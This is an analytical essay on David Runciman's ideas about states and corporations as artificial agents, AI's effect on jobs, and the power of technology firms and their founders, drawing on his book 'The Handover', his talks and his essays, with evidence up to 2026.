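# David Runciman's essays and talks on AI, ChatGPT and political power since 2022

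## Who Runciman is and what he has said about AI

David Runciman (born 1967) is a British historian of political thought who writes and broadcasts about politics for a general audience. He was Professor of Politics at Cambridge until 2024, when he resigned to work full time on his podcast, *Past Present Future*, and he is now an honorary professor there. He started the podcast, a twice-weekly history of ideas, in April 2023, a year after his current-affairs show, *Talking Politics*, ended. He has also written for the *London Review of Books*, a fortnightly paper of long essays, since 1996. According to the paper's contributor page, *David Runciman*, he has written more than a hundred pieces for it, on subjects from Lance Armstrong to Donald Trump.

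Runciman came to artificial intelligence (AI) from the theory of the state rather than from computer science. He was interested in an old puzzle about whether organisations themselves act when a government declares war or a company signs a contract, or whether only the people in them do. His first book, *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997), grew out of a doctoral thesis in this area. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he brought the puzzle to a much wider readership in *The Handover* (2023), subtitled *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*. He argues there that states and corporations do act. He sees them as artificial agents, made by people and able to take decisions and carry them out without being persons. In his view, they long predate AI and are still more powerful than it, and AI's effects on us will depend a good deal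 on which of them controls it.

### States and corporations as artificial agents

The introduction to *The Handover* begins by describing states and corporations in terms that readers in 2023 would have taken to be about AI. People build superhuman machines in their own image. The machines work, though nobody quite understands how, and people grow richer, healthier and dependent on them. They then worry that the machines might start taking decisions for themselves. Runciman identifies the machines a few pages later, when he explains that we have lived this story before. His examples include the UK, China, BP, Tata and Amazon.

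He means this as more than a figure of speech. For Runciman, an agent is anything that can act in the world, and acting does not require thinking. A thermostat turns on the heating without understanding what it is doing or why. So he does not need to show that a state is conscious to call it an agent. He is wary of saying that groups have minds, partly because people who want to silence a dissenter have so often appealed to what the group thinks. But he also holds that nobody can explain the dominance of modern states and companies by adding up the thoughts and actions of their members. He does not settle whether what is left over is a mind, a will or just "a big, clunking fist".

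His first chapter opens with the simplest case, a river-crossing game from management courses. A team has to cross a carpet that stands for a river, using a few scraps of paper as islands. Nobody can stretch the distance alone, so the team must become a kind of lifting device made of people.

A state does this on a scale that no team can match. In a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, published in edited form as the *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, Runciman said that states and corporations outlive human beings and can follow a decision through with an enormous organisation behind it. They also run on rules. He described democracy as an algorithm that turns inputs into outputs, with the civil service keeping it running as the people at the top change. He doesn't mean it as an insult when he calls a state a robot, because he thinks running on rules is mostly a good thing and that personal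 rule is inefficient, corrupt and dangerous.

Runciman acknowledges that a state differs from a chatbot because it consists of people. His practical reply is that the more an organisation resembles us, the harder we should look for the ways it differs, because otherwise we fail to hold it responsible for the choices it makes on our behalf. This is a good reason to study organisations as agents but a weaker reason to call them machines, since a civil servant, unlike a thermostat, can refuse an order, leak it or resign over it.

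He concedes much of this. He writes that states and corporations have not yet entirely escaped their human make-up, and Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Handover* quotes his view that humans "are the source of" the state's "ability to function". His argument depends on states being closely but not completely like robots, because he fears that AI may let states and companies dispense with the people inside them. If they were already machines in the full sense, AI would change much less.

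### The First and Second Singularity

Futurists use "the Singularity" for a point at which advances in machine technology would change what it is to be human. Runciman uses "the First Singularity" for the rise of the modern state, from the seventeenth century, and of the modern corporation, from the eighteenth and nineteenth. Economic growth, close to flat for millennia, surged in the past two hundred years. Life expectancy more than doubled. Education and leisure, once the privileges of an elite, spread widely, though not equitably.

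Runciman acknowledges other explanations for the transformation of human life, including the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck. Sometimes he claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" the change, which is hard to deny. At other times he says they built the modern world. His idea of a First Singularity seems to depend on something closer to this stronger claim, because if science and steam were mostly responsible, then artificial agents did not remake human life, and their rise is a weaker precedent for AI.

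Runciman starts in the seventeenth century because modern states and corporations, unlike earlier ones, can be copied. Long life comes first in the list he gave Lewis of what makes something a robot, but he says in the book that Rome and the Catholic Church do not qualify, even though both were long-lived. The Roman Republic and then the Empire lasted longer than any state that exists today, and the Church, which is a corporate body, has lasted two thousand years. Pre-modern ways of organising collective life were very hard to move from one place to another, whereas the modern blueprint works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea, which are both prosperous but have little else in common.

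Whether a state can be transplanted is a better test of its likeness to a machine than how long it lasts, because a machine's design works more or less regardless of who operates it and where. Runciman admits that transplanting a state is harder than it looks, and that many people have fooled themselves about this. Each failed attempt is slight evidence against the likeness, because it suggests that the place and the people mattered.

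The Second Singularity is the change that AI may bring. Runciman says that if it happens, states and corporations will still dominate the world and will have contributed to the change in two ways. They came before AI as an earlier kind of artificial agent, and their money and power made it possible to build AI.

Kirkus Reviews describes the two Singularities differently and places both in the future of AI. In its version, machines do our work for us in the First, then do our thinking in the Second and discover that humans are disposable. In Runciman's introduction, the First Singularity is centuries old and involved no computers, which is why he numbers them. Readers who start from the Kirkus version will miss this historical argument.

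Runciman asks how AI will get on with the artificial agents already in charge, states and corporations, whereas most discussion of AI compares it with human intelligence. States and corporations may compete to control AI, and when he wrote the book China, the United States, the European Union and India were already going about this in different ways. Or states, corporations and AI systems may have more in common with each other than with us, and cooperate in ways that leave humans out. In either case, he expects humans to be fairly powerless. He thinks we will have to pick sides among artificial agents by asking "which of them gives us the best chance of still being us".

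Reviews were mixed. In the *Literary Review*, Blake Smith found the arguments a salutary corrective to writers who treat AI as a kind of magic and its arrival as a return to a pre-modern world. Eagleton (2023) was much harsher in the *New Statesman*, arguing in *David Runciman’s armchair politics* that the book leaves the supremacy of the state unquestioned and ignores its inequities. "Ignores" is too strong, at least for the introduction, where Runciman lists global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental ruin among the things that states and corporations have done. The complaint about supremacy is harder to answer, because a reader who must choose between states, corporations and AI isn't offered the option of having less of all three.

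### Hobbes's automaton

The picture of the state as a machine comes from Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651. Leviathan is Hobbes's name for the state, which he saw as an artificial person made up of its subjects. The book's frontispiece shows a giant whose body is a crowd of little people. Runciman told Lewis that he had read the book many times before he noticed that Hobbes calls the state a robot in the first line. Hobbes used the word "automaton", Runciman explained, because the word "robot" didn't exist until the 1920s.

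Hobbes doesn't mention the state until the fifth sentence of *Leviathan*, where he calls it "an artificial man". He begins by saying that human art imitates nature, which is God's art, so well that it can make an "artificial animal". In the second sentence he describes "automata" as engines that move themselves by springs and wheels, like a watch, and asks why we should not say that they have an artificial life. He then describes the living body as clockwork, with the heart for a spring, the nerves for strings and the joints for wheels, before saying that art goes further and imitates man.

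So the first line does not mention the state, and the word "automata" refers to watches. Runciman's version condenses a reasonable reading. If a self-moving engine has artificial life, and the state is the same art applied to a grander model, then the state is a higher kind of automaton. In print he is more careful. He writes of an image of the state as an automaton, "a giant artificial man", and immediately asks how literally we can take it.

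It is less clear that Hobbes meant by "automaton" what we mean by "robot". Ziyaad Bhorat argues in a conference paper that students of Hobbes have largely neglected his automata, and that the word had come to cover things that happen by chance or spontaneously as well as things that move themselves. Spontaneity fits poorly with Runciman's robots, which follow rules. But Bhorat also concludes that the Hobbesian state is an "automated artifice" that acts on the human will, which brings his reading fairly close to Runciman's.

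Runciman mainly takes from Hobbes a bet about safety. Hobbes wrote after decades of religious war in Europe. As Runciman retold it to Lewis, Hobbes bet that a lumbering giant with no feelings, passions or beliefs about God would look frightening but give people a safer world than the one they had. Runciman thinks Hobbes won the bet, but also that the same giants could now kill us all.

### The record, from 2017 to 2026

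Runciman's interest in AI predates ChatGPT. He gave a talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), at a symposium on kinds of intelligence at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now named NeurIPS. According to the summary, he was interested in how robots differ from corporations and markets, and in what happens to democracy when people delegate decisions to machines. On 22 January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, the technology podcast *Exponential View* published an interview with him. The host's summary in Azhar (2020), *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*, also fits the main argument of *The Handover*, that corporations and states are artificial decision-making machines we have lived with for hundreds of years.

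ChatGPT gave him a larger audience and some new examples. The book's introduction includes chairs that look like avocados, drawn by the image generator DALL-E, and GPT-4's score in the top tenth on a bar examination. These examples aged quickly, as he expected, and the caption under the chairs reads "already looking quaint". He worked out the main lines of his theory before generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) was in general use, so he did not fit it to the headlines of 2023, but nor did he base it on what such systems do well or badly.

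Runciman commented on AI most often between August and November 2023, around the book's publication. *The Guardian* published his essay on AI and jobs on 19 August. For *Inside the mind of Elon Musk* (2023), which *The Guardian Weekly* printed on 29 September, he spent the summer following the same Twitter accounts as Musk. How To Academy posted a talk with Hannah MacInnes in September, and the Edinburgh Futures Institute hosted another with Shannon Vallor. His conversation with Lewis took place at the Cambridge Literary Festival on 19 November, five days after the American edition came out. They began by discussing the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, two days before the event.

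The spoken material needs more caution than the book, both because of slips like the one about Hobbes's first line and because it can be unclear whether "machines" means states or AI systems. In the quotations advertising *Machine minds*, his interview with Ros Taylor for The Bunker, Runciman says that we are still unsure whether "these machines" will be good for us or kill us all, and that we have turned "these machines" into vast bureaucratic engines. The second remark must be about states, but the first could be about states, AI systems or both. Runciman intends this overlap, but it can leave a listener unsure what evidence would count against a given claim.

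The *London Review of Books* lists no article by Runciman since November 2022 that names AI in its title. He wrote there about Martin Wolf and capitalism in March 2023, Tony Blair's advice to leaders in October 2024 and Friedrich von Hayek in May 2025. His later subjects were falling birth rates, gamification, the cult of longevity and, in the issue dated 10 December 2026, conspiracy theories.

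## What the history of work says about AI and jobs

Runciman's *Guardian* essay *The end of work* (2023) applies his view of companies as artificial agents to employment. The essay is more hopeful than its title, as he expects AI to change what we understand by work much more than to abolish it. He bases this partly on what employers want from people and partly on what happened after earlier machines arrived. He worries most about people starting out in offices.

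### Why a task is not a job

Runciman starts with tennis. In 2021 the Australian and US Opens used machines instead of line judges, the officials who call whether a ball is in or out. The machines are more accurate, and organisers can program them to shout "Out!" in a human-sounding voice. In 2017, in the best known study of automation, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated a 98% chance that computers would take over sports officiating within 20 years.

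Yet Runciman says that more people work in sports officiating than ever before. Cricket matches used to have two umpires and now have three, plus a referee to watch the players' behaviour. Football matches have up to five officials, plus teams who study the replays. The National Basketball Association employs 25 people full time at its replay centre in New Jersey. He gives no total for the profession, then or now, so these examples only illustrate his claim. But they make it plausible that a machine for settling decisions can create work for the people who run it, interpret it and pass on the result.

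His explanation is that Frey and Osborne treat work as a series of tasks and ask how well a machine could do them. He sees a job as a position that an organisation creates for several reasons, of which efficiency is only one. Sports bodies also care how a game looks, so they put a person between the machine and the player who has to accept its verdict. Companies similarly need people because without them the machines would appear to be in charge, an impression he thinks is dangerous while people still matter. He expects plenty of work in hospitals, where doctors will have to explain what the machines have found, and managers, lawyers and ethicists will have to decide whether the arrangement is working.

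Jobs also last longer than tasks. A furniture maker might build thousands of tables in a working life, and the job lasts because the organisation behind it does. Runciman thinks this stability is already weakening, because many companies are smaller and shorter-lived than they were, and because work becomes more task-oriented as machines get better at tasks. He expects young people to have many jobs that don't add up to a career. He also says that machines can't really take jobs, since a machine needs no holidays, healthcare or redundancy pay, and work without those things isn't a job. This is true on his definition, but an employer might prefer a machine for the same reasons.

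Runciman is less optimistic about work that the public never sees. Appearance matters less there, and machines can now gather data, process information and search for precedents more reliably than people. He warns that clerks, administrative assistants and paralegals "might not be OK".

### The line judges leave Wimbledon

Runciman's best example of an organisation that cared about appearance was Wimbledon, which still had line judges in 2023. He wrote that the judges, dressed by Ralph Lauren and standing against the grass, were "mainly there for their uniforms".

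In October 2024 Wimbledon announced that it would replace its line judges with electronic line calling. According to the ATP Tour, which runs the men's professional circuit, the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, judged the technology "sufficiently robust" after tests at that year's tournament. It was used on every match court in 2025. That left the French Open as the only major tournament with line judges, according to the BBC's *Wimbledon brings in electronic line calling for 2025*.

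Accuracy was apparently not the only reason Wimbledon replaced its line judges. The BBC also reported that the men's tour had forced the change by adopting electronic calling at all its events from 2025. So a club that, on Runciman's account, valued its line judges for their looks gave way to a body that wanted the same system everywhere. This is compatible with his view of jobs, because he never said that all organisations want the same things. But it makes the view less useful for predicting who will keep their job, since another organisation may be able to overrule what the employer wants.

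Fortune (2024) reported that chair umpires would stay on court, and a commentary from City St George's, University of London, notes that Wimbledon kept 80 former line judges as assistants, although they no longer make calls, which had been their main task. The replacement of line judges does not yet vindicate Frey and Osborne, because their 98% estimate was for sports officials in general and their 20-year period runs until 2037.

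Addicott, in *Removal Of Wimbledon Line Judges 'The Right Thing To Do'*, reports a concern that removing line judges may close off a route to becoming an umpire. Runciman didn't raise this concern, and had treated line judging as display. If it was also how umpires learned their trade, it had something in common with the junior office jobs he was worried about.

### Whether audiences can tell

Music is a harder test of the idea that audiences want people, because listeners can't see who made a recording. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If 85% were, genuine listening to AI music would make up less than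 0.5% of all streams.

The low figure is weaker support for Runciman than it looks, because it partly reflects Deezer's policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. People are also bad at telling AI songs from human ones. In Deezer's 2025 survey, which the polling firm Ipsos carried out in eight countries, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one.

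The next year's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) suggests that this matters outside a test. Among people who stream music, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one in their playlists. These new subscribers are not the people Ipsos surveyed, and a single track was enough to count, but many listeners probably have AI music without knowing it. In the survey, 80% of people favoured labelling AI music, while only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter it out.

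Deezer sells its detection technology, so it has an interest in persuading people that labels matter, but it seems right that they do. Listeners' preference for human musicians can't help those musicians much unless someone tells listeners which tracks humans made. Runciman's paralegals have the same problem, because a client can't easily tell who or what found a list of precedents, but his referees don't, because the crowd can see them.

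### Twenty-five million horses

Runciman looks to the Industrial Revolution for reassurance. Machines destroyed whole ways of life, especially on the land, and the transition was grim for those who went through it. But the factories that brought in the machines also created new tasks, and in the end there were many more jobs than before. He thinks this has happened repeatedly, though he also offers the horse as the best counterexample.

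When the first Model T Ford appeared in 1908, the United States had about 25 million horses and 90 million people, or one horse for every 3.6 people. By 1960 it had 3 million horses and nearly 180 million people, or one horse for every 60. Meanwhile, the car industry had generated at least 7 million net new jobs by 1950, 11% of the American workforce at the time, but hardly any of the new work was for horses.

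The number of horses fell from 25 million to 3 million over 52 years, or about 4% a year. Horses can live for more than twenty years, so in principle their owners could have achieved much of this decline by breeding fewer foals, without getting rid of the animals they already had. Runciman doesn't make this point, but it is relevant to what has happened in offices since he wrote.

Runciman puts little weight on one reason people might not go the same way, which is that smart machines can't switch between entirely different tasks. Cars can't step over obstacles or swim through streams, but people built an economy around them, with roads to suit their limitations.

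He was right not to rely on this. Even in 2023 the remark was truer of AlphaZero, the chess-playing program he uses as an example, than of chatbots that could write both essays and code. It is becoming less true of physical work. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practised ten household and light industrial tasks five times each, then attempted them in new rooms. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts from a conveyor, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

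Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a real robot of the same type in *HomeBody*. They connected GPT Astra to a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and the system tidied a kitchen it had not seen before without extra training. In both experiments, a single model could switch between quite different household jobs. The simulated robots' main shortcoming was a lack of dexterity with dishes and clothes, which is a weak basis for confidence about the future of human employment.

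For Runciman, the important difference between horses and people is that people complain. People have a say in organisations, unlike the horses that organisations phased out, and he adds that "we had better use it".

### Workers who are never hired

This defence works best for people who already work for an organisation. Employees who hear that their company wants to replace them can bargain, strike, sue or talk to a newspaper. Someone who applies for a job and hears nothing can't do much of this, and usually can't find out whether AI was involved. People who might have applied for a job that a company decided never to advertise won't know that they have something to complain about.

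Recent American evidence suggests that the trouble may be in white-collar hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, it would have about 33.4 million, so roughly 1.5 million are missing. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

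They name AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed, and the size of the gap depends on whether the old trend would have continued. The timing is also a reason for caution, because April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, which is very early for companies to have reorganised their hiring around it.

The figures for junior jobs suggest a more direct link to AI. In industries that use it widely, the share of job postings that were entry-level was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. The researchers are cautious about causes, but the study's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page is bolder. It describes AI as "narrowing the first rung of office careers" but also opening new routes between jobs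 for those who can reach them.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, got closer to the cause by using monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among experienced workers held steady. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so the fall isn't just due to young people working for companies in trouble. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work rather than assists with it. Runciman voiced a similar fear for clerks and paralegals in 2023, before such data existed.

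Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. They detected no effect on employment, but found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. The employment result may be compatible with that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because a fall among the youngest workers can disappear in the total for an occupation. The results on pay are harder to reconcile, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay.

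If Edlich and Slok are right, the hopeful half of Runciman's essay also has a problem. They found the largest decline in wage growth, 24.3%, among service workers, many of whom presumably spend their days dealing with people. Runciman expected there to be lots of work of that kind but said little about what it would pay.

The newest figures are more encouraging. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that American employers had 214,000 more openings in October 2026 than in September. Finance and insurance added 162,000 and professional and business services 108,000, together more than the whole net increase. These are among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. But this is only one month of data, and not every opening leads to a hire. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, and layoffs stayed near a historic low of 1%. People with jobs are mostly keeping them,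 but that doesn't help people who are looking for one.

*Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (Harker, 2026) helps explain why companies would stop hiring juniors even if they will need senior people later. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sees junior jobs as a form of training that employers had been subsidising until AI cut the subsidy. This fits Runciman's own distinction, because the job had a purpose beyond the task. It also suggests that he drew the line in slightly the wrong place, because back-room jobs existed for reasons that had nothing to do with appearance. But a company that trains juniors may lose them to a competitor, so each company has some incentive to leave the training to others, even if all of them would be better off with more trained people.

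An applicant can't fix this by complaining to any one employer, but applicants can vote, which gives them some say in the state. Irwin and Brown also describe a proposal from Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, for governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Sperling would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and argues that workers with several offers can demand better pay and conditions. By Runciman's definition these would be jobs like any others, since a state is also an organisation that creates positions for its own reasons.

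## What the conduct of technology companies shows about power

In his essay on work, Runciman looks at organisations from the position of their employees. He has also examined how much power the famous leaders of technology companies have. He thinks they have less than most people imagine, because they depend on the structure of the company and, beyond that, on the state. OpenAI gave him an example in November 2023, although what happened soon afterwards surprised him.

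### The sacking of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who had become the public face of AI, on a Friday evening, and Lewis and Runciman discussed it that Sunday. Runciman said that Altman had no idea the dismissal was coming and that Microsoft, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, heard about it one minute beforehand.

As Lewis explained, OpenAI began as a non-profit research institution and later added a profit-making division. Its directors had a duty to guard the integrity of the product rather than maximise returns for shareholders. Runciman said that three of the six were affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and were worried that AI would kill us all. They needed only one more vote to remove a chief executive they thought too interested in money. Runciman compared the sacking to being fired by ChatGPT. He concluded that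 organisations stand between super-smart people and super-smart machines, and that their internal structures are "just as important as the algorithm inside the machine".

The press attributed Altman's firing to effective altruism, while the board said only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Runciman's point about structure doesn't depend on the motive, since four votes out of six were enough to remove him.

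Altman was back within the week. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board. This refutes Runciman's claim to the audience that even Altman was "at the mercy of the board". The company's rules allowed the board to dismiss him, but pressure from employees and investors reversed the decision within days.

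Altman needed the support of hundreds of employees, many of whom had a financial interest in keeping the company together, and of a much larger corporation that was ready to hire them. He was not powerful as an individual, so Runciman's broader claim that people get this kind of power from organisations holds up fairly well. His comparison with ChatGPT is weaker, because OpenAI's staff got the decision reversed by threatening to resign, which the parts of a chatbot can't do.

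In October 2025 OpenAI's profit-making division became a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft, and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. A charitable body therefore still formally chooses the people who can dismiss the chief executive. After the events of 2023, it would presumably think harder about how the staff and Microsoft would respond to a dismissal.

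### Founders and managers

Runciman rejects what he calls Silicon Valley's creation myth, in which a company succeeds because its founder had a brilliant idea. One person with a brilliant idea, he says, "will not take over anything but your shed". His best counterexample is Amazon. The idea of selling books by post, without paying for a shop, was about a hundred years old, and he says everyone else was having it too. Jeff Bezos's genius was for building a company that could do it on an enormous scale.

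This argument works well for books. But Lewis had a point when she said that Amazon now makes most of its money from hosting data and taking a cut of other people's sales, and Runciman didn't address it. Renting out computing power was a newer idea than mail order. OpenAI is a harder case for him, because it produced ChatGPT despite being, by his own description, a "slightly weird" organisation. It seems that a company can take over the world without an especially good corporate structure, though it may need some structure.

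Runciman also sees a pattern in how technology companies age. Rule-breaking founders acquire a board and investors, become very rich, and give way to "very boring Harvard MBAs", because the companies know the strength of old-fashioned, rule-governed ways of doing things. His example is Apple, where Tim Cook succeeded Steve Jobs, though it is an imperfect one because Jobs was gravely ill when he resigned in 2011 and Cook's MBA is from Duke. Lewis mentioned Eric Schmidt at Google and Sheryl Sandberg at Facebook, and contrasted them with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, who never called in a "grown up".

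But Sandberg worked under Mark Zuckerberg, who kept control of Facebook, now Meta, through shares with extra votes. Altman had no such shares, which largely explains why a board could dismiss him but couldn't have dismissed Zuckerberg. This difference supports Runciman's view that the make-up of a corporate board is very important, even if it is "the most boring subject known to humankind", but counts against his claim that founders all give way to managers.

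He allows for one possible exception, Elon Musk. Musk's purchase of Twitter for $44 billion looked crazy, but Runciman noted that Musk's net worth regularly rises or falls by more than $10 billion in a day with Tesla's share price. Runciman made no prediction about whether Musk could go on running his companies "like a personal fiefdom". In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give Musk shares worth up to about $1 trillion, so he was still a possible exception at that point.

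### Reading Twitter as Elon Musk

In the summer of 2023, *The Guardian* gave Runciman a closer look at Musk by setting up an experimental Twitter account that followed only the roughly 300 people Musk followed. Runciman had never really been on Twitter before, and told Lewis that he found it "extremely freaky". He got a clear sense of Musk's political view and described it as very pro-Russia and very anti-Ukraine.

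Then Musk changed the algorithm and many more adverts appeared, all for *Oppenheimer* and *Napoleon*. Runciman inferred that the system selected films likely to appeal to someone like Musk, and he noticed people telling Musk that *Napoleon* was about him. He disagreed, and thought Musk was neither the Napoleon nor the Oppenheimer of our world.

What Runciman saw of Musk's politics is better evidence than the adverts, though people don't always agree with the accounts they follow. The adverts show very little because studios were promoting both films in 2023 and Runciman had no ordinary account to compare with Musk's.

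Lewis drew a different lesson from Musk's Twitter. She had said earlier that people want to imagine Zuckerberg sitting at "a big dial marked racism", when systems too complicated for anyone to understand determine what Facebook shows them. But Musk had changed Twitter so that replies from people who paid him $8 a month appeared higher up, and in her view he really had been turning the dial. This is awkward for Runciman, who thinks we look for human decision-makers because they make us more comfortable, since sometimes there is one to find. Musk had dissolved Twitter's board when he bought the company, so nobody inside it could outvote him.

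### An army and a currency

Even Musk lacks an army and a currency, the two things Runciman thinks matter most. Today's most powerful companies also lack both, although the East India Company had an army. Runciman calls the American state "the most powerful robot in the world" because it has nuclear weapons and the dollar. He says that when Zuckerberg planned a currency called Libra, the US Treasury "killed it like that".

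Facebook announced Libra in June 2019. Regulators in several countries objected, partners including Visa and Mastercard withdrew, and the project's backers sold off what was left in January 2022. Runciman is right that governments won, but they did so partly by making other companies nervous, which is a slower and less certain kind of power than he implies. In 2025 the United States passed a law that allows private companies to issue digital tokens pegged to the dollar. These tokens depend on the dollar rather than compete with it, so the state keeps its monopoly while letting companies profit from it.

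Runciman also looks at emergencies. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, bank executives went to the state for help. Lewis said that when cryptocurrency schemes failed, there was no deposit protection and nobody came to the rescue. A state that fears for its existence will spend money in ways that would get the head of a company fired, and it can afford to because it has taxpayers to bail it out. Runciman says that the United States wasted more money in the Second World War than any organisation ever has, but that its spending then and in the Cold War also produced the internet.

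### Selling to the state

If the state has the most money and the most force, an ambitious company will want to be close to it. Runciman made this argument about Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, in *Competition is for losers* (*London Review of Books*, 2021). Thiel is a libertarian who would like private technology to break the state's control over money. But he also believes that every successful business is a monopoly, and Runciman thinks Thiel noticed that the state is the best monopoly.

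Palantir began by courting mid-level military officials. Its software let junior officers make charts and slides that seemed to connect scattered information, their superiors came to expect such presentations, and big contracts followed. The contracts didn't show that the software worked. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the company let people wonder whether its tools had helped, and *New York* magazine later concluded that they hadn't. In December 2016 Thiel brought the heads of the largest technology firms to meet Donald Trump, then president-elect. Palantir was included, though it was tiny by comparison and the only defence contractor there. Five years later its shares were worth more than $50 billion.

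Runciman considers whether Thiel's libertarianism is a pretence, but finds another explanation in the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that a state may raise taxes only to protect people and their property. Such a minimal state would have no welfare budget, but it would still need to spend a great deal on security, which would mean contracts for suppliers. Runciman concludes that unregulated capitalism and state capitalism are closely aligned, because deregulation removes whatever might restrain the security state or its suppliers.

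This is a good account of Palantir. It is less convincing when Runciman extends it, as he did with Lewis, to "so much of how Silicon Valley makes its money", because Meta relies on advertising and Apple on selling phones. He is also inconsistent about Thiel. He told Lewis that Thiel is rich because he was wrong about Facebook, which Thiel had wanted Zuckerberg to sell for $1 billion. In the essay, Runciman writes that Thiel sold much of his own stake too early and made most of his money from defence contracts.

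If a company can persuade an army to buy software that may not work, the company has some power over the army, and the army's size is an advantage to the company. Runciman can reply that Thiel needed the state far more than it needed him. Thiel suggested more than 150 people for senior jobs in Trump's first administration, and almost none of them got one.

Runciman returned to money and power in March 2023 in *But how?*, a review of Martin Wolf's *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism* for the *London Review of Books*. The review explains why a state with superior powers may fail to use them, though it says little about technology and doesn't mention ChatGPT, which was then four months old. Wolf wants a strong state and a vibrant capitalism to keep each other in check. Runciman answers that each side will treat the other's restraint as a chance to demand more, so neither wants to show restraint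 first. Wolf makes many proposals, including a public regulator to oversee news algorithms, but doesn't explain how regulators would get the power to take on "overmighty corporations".

Runciman is open to the same complaint. Eight months later he told Lewis that it is hard to change people's habits but "not hard to rewire corporations", though doing so is "very political". He was talking about climate change and citing an estimate, which he wasn't sure of, that 100 corporations are responsible for 70% of carbon emissions. By the standard of his own review, he should have gone on to explain the politics.

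*Feeding Time at the Trough*, from February 2025, is about Trump's second inauguration. In the passages that Grunberg reproduces in *Cost-cutter*, Runciman takes the presence of Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos, who had come to Trump, as a sign of how much more Trump had to offer than in 2017. Runciman expected corruption, which he says thrives on "personal relationships and private fiefdoms". He also doubted that Trump and Musk would stay friends for long, and they fell out in public that June.

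The essay complicates his picture of the state as the strongest machine. He had told Lewis that Trump was dangerous because he was "hyperpersonalizing the impersonal machine". In the essay, he warned that confidence in the dollar, the government's credit or the impartiality of the law can be hard to recover once lost. The dollar was half of his case for American supremacy, so a president who uses the state to hand out favours could attract billionaires while weakening the power that drew them.

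### Whose state?

Eagleton doubts that the state was ever impersonal. In his review of *The Handover*, he argues that the state worked for a particular class, forcing open markets for investors and securing cheap labour through coercion. Runciman writes that "we" handed control to states and corporations in return for safer and healthier lives. Eagleton asks whether "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, and calls the process "a smash-and-grab". He also thinks that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it to mean little more than "collective". If Eagleton is right, Runciman's use of the word makes any attempt to make the state answer to ordinary people look like a category mistake, when it may only be difficult.

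Runciman partly answers Eagleton. He told Lewis that the modern state has created the worst wars in history and is "capable of genocide", and that whether it does good or harm depends on how we design the institutions. His essay on Thiel also describes a security state that enriches well-connected capitalists, which is fairly close to Eagleton's view. But a state capable of terrible things might do them to anyone, whereas Eagleton says it did them to some people for the benefit of others. Runciman's exchange with Lewis about the East India Company shows this difference. When she brought up the company's army, he used it to make a point about what Tesla and Meta lack, and didn't mention what that army did in India.

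### Two disputes in 2026

Eagleton mostly objects to state supremacy as an ideal. Two disputes between the American government and AI companies are relevant to the separate question of whether states are still supreme.

In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, which threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued. The state could punish a supplier severely, but the threat of punishment hadn't made Anthropic agree. Anthropic also behaved quite unlike Thiel, who in Runciman's account gets as close as he can to the people who award the contracts.

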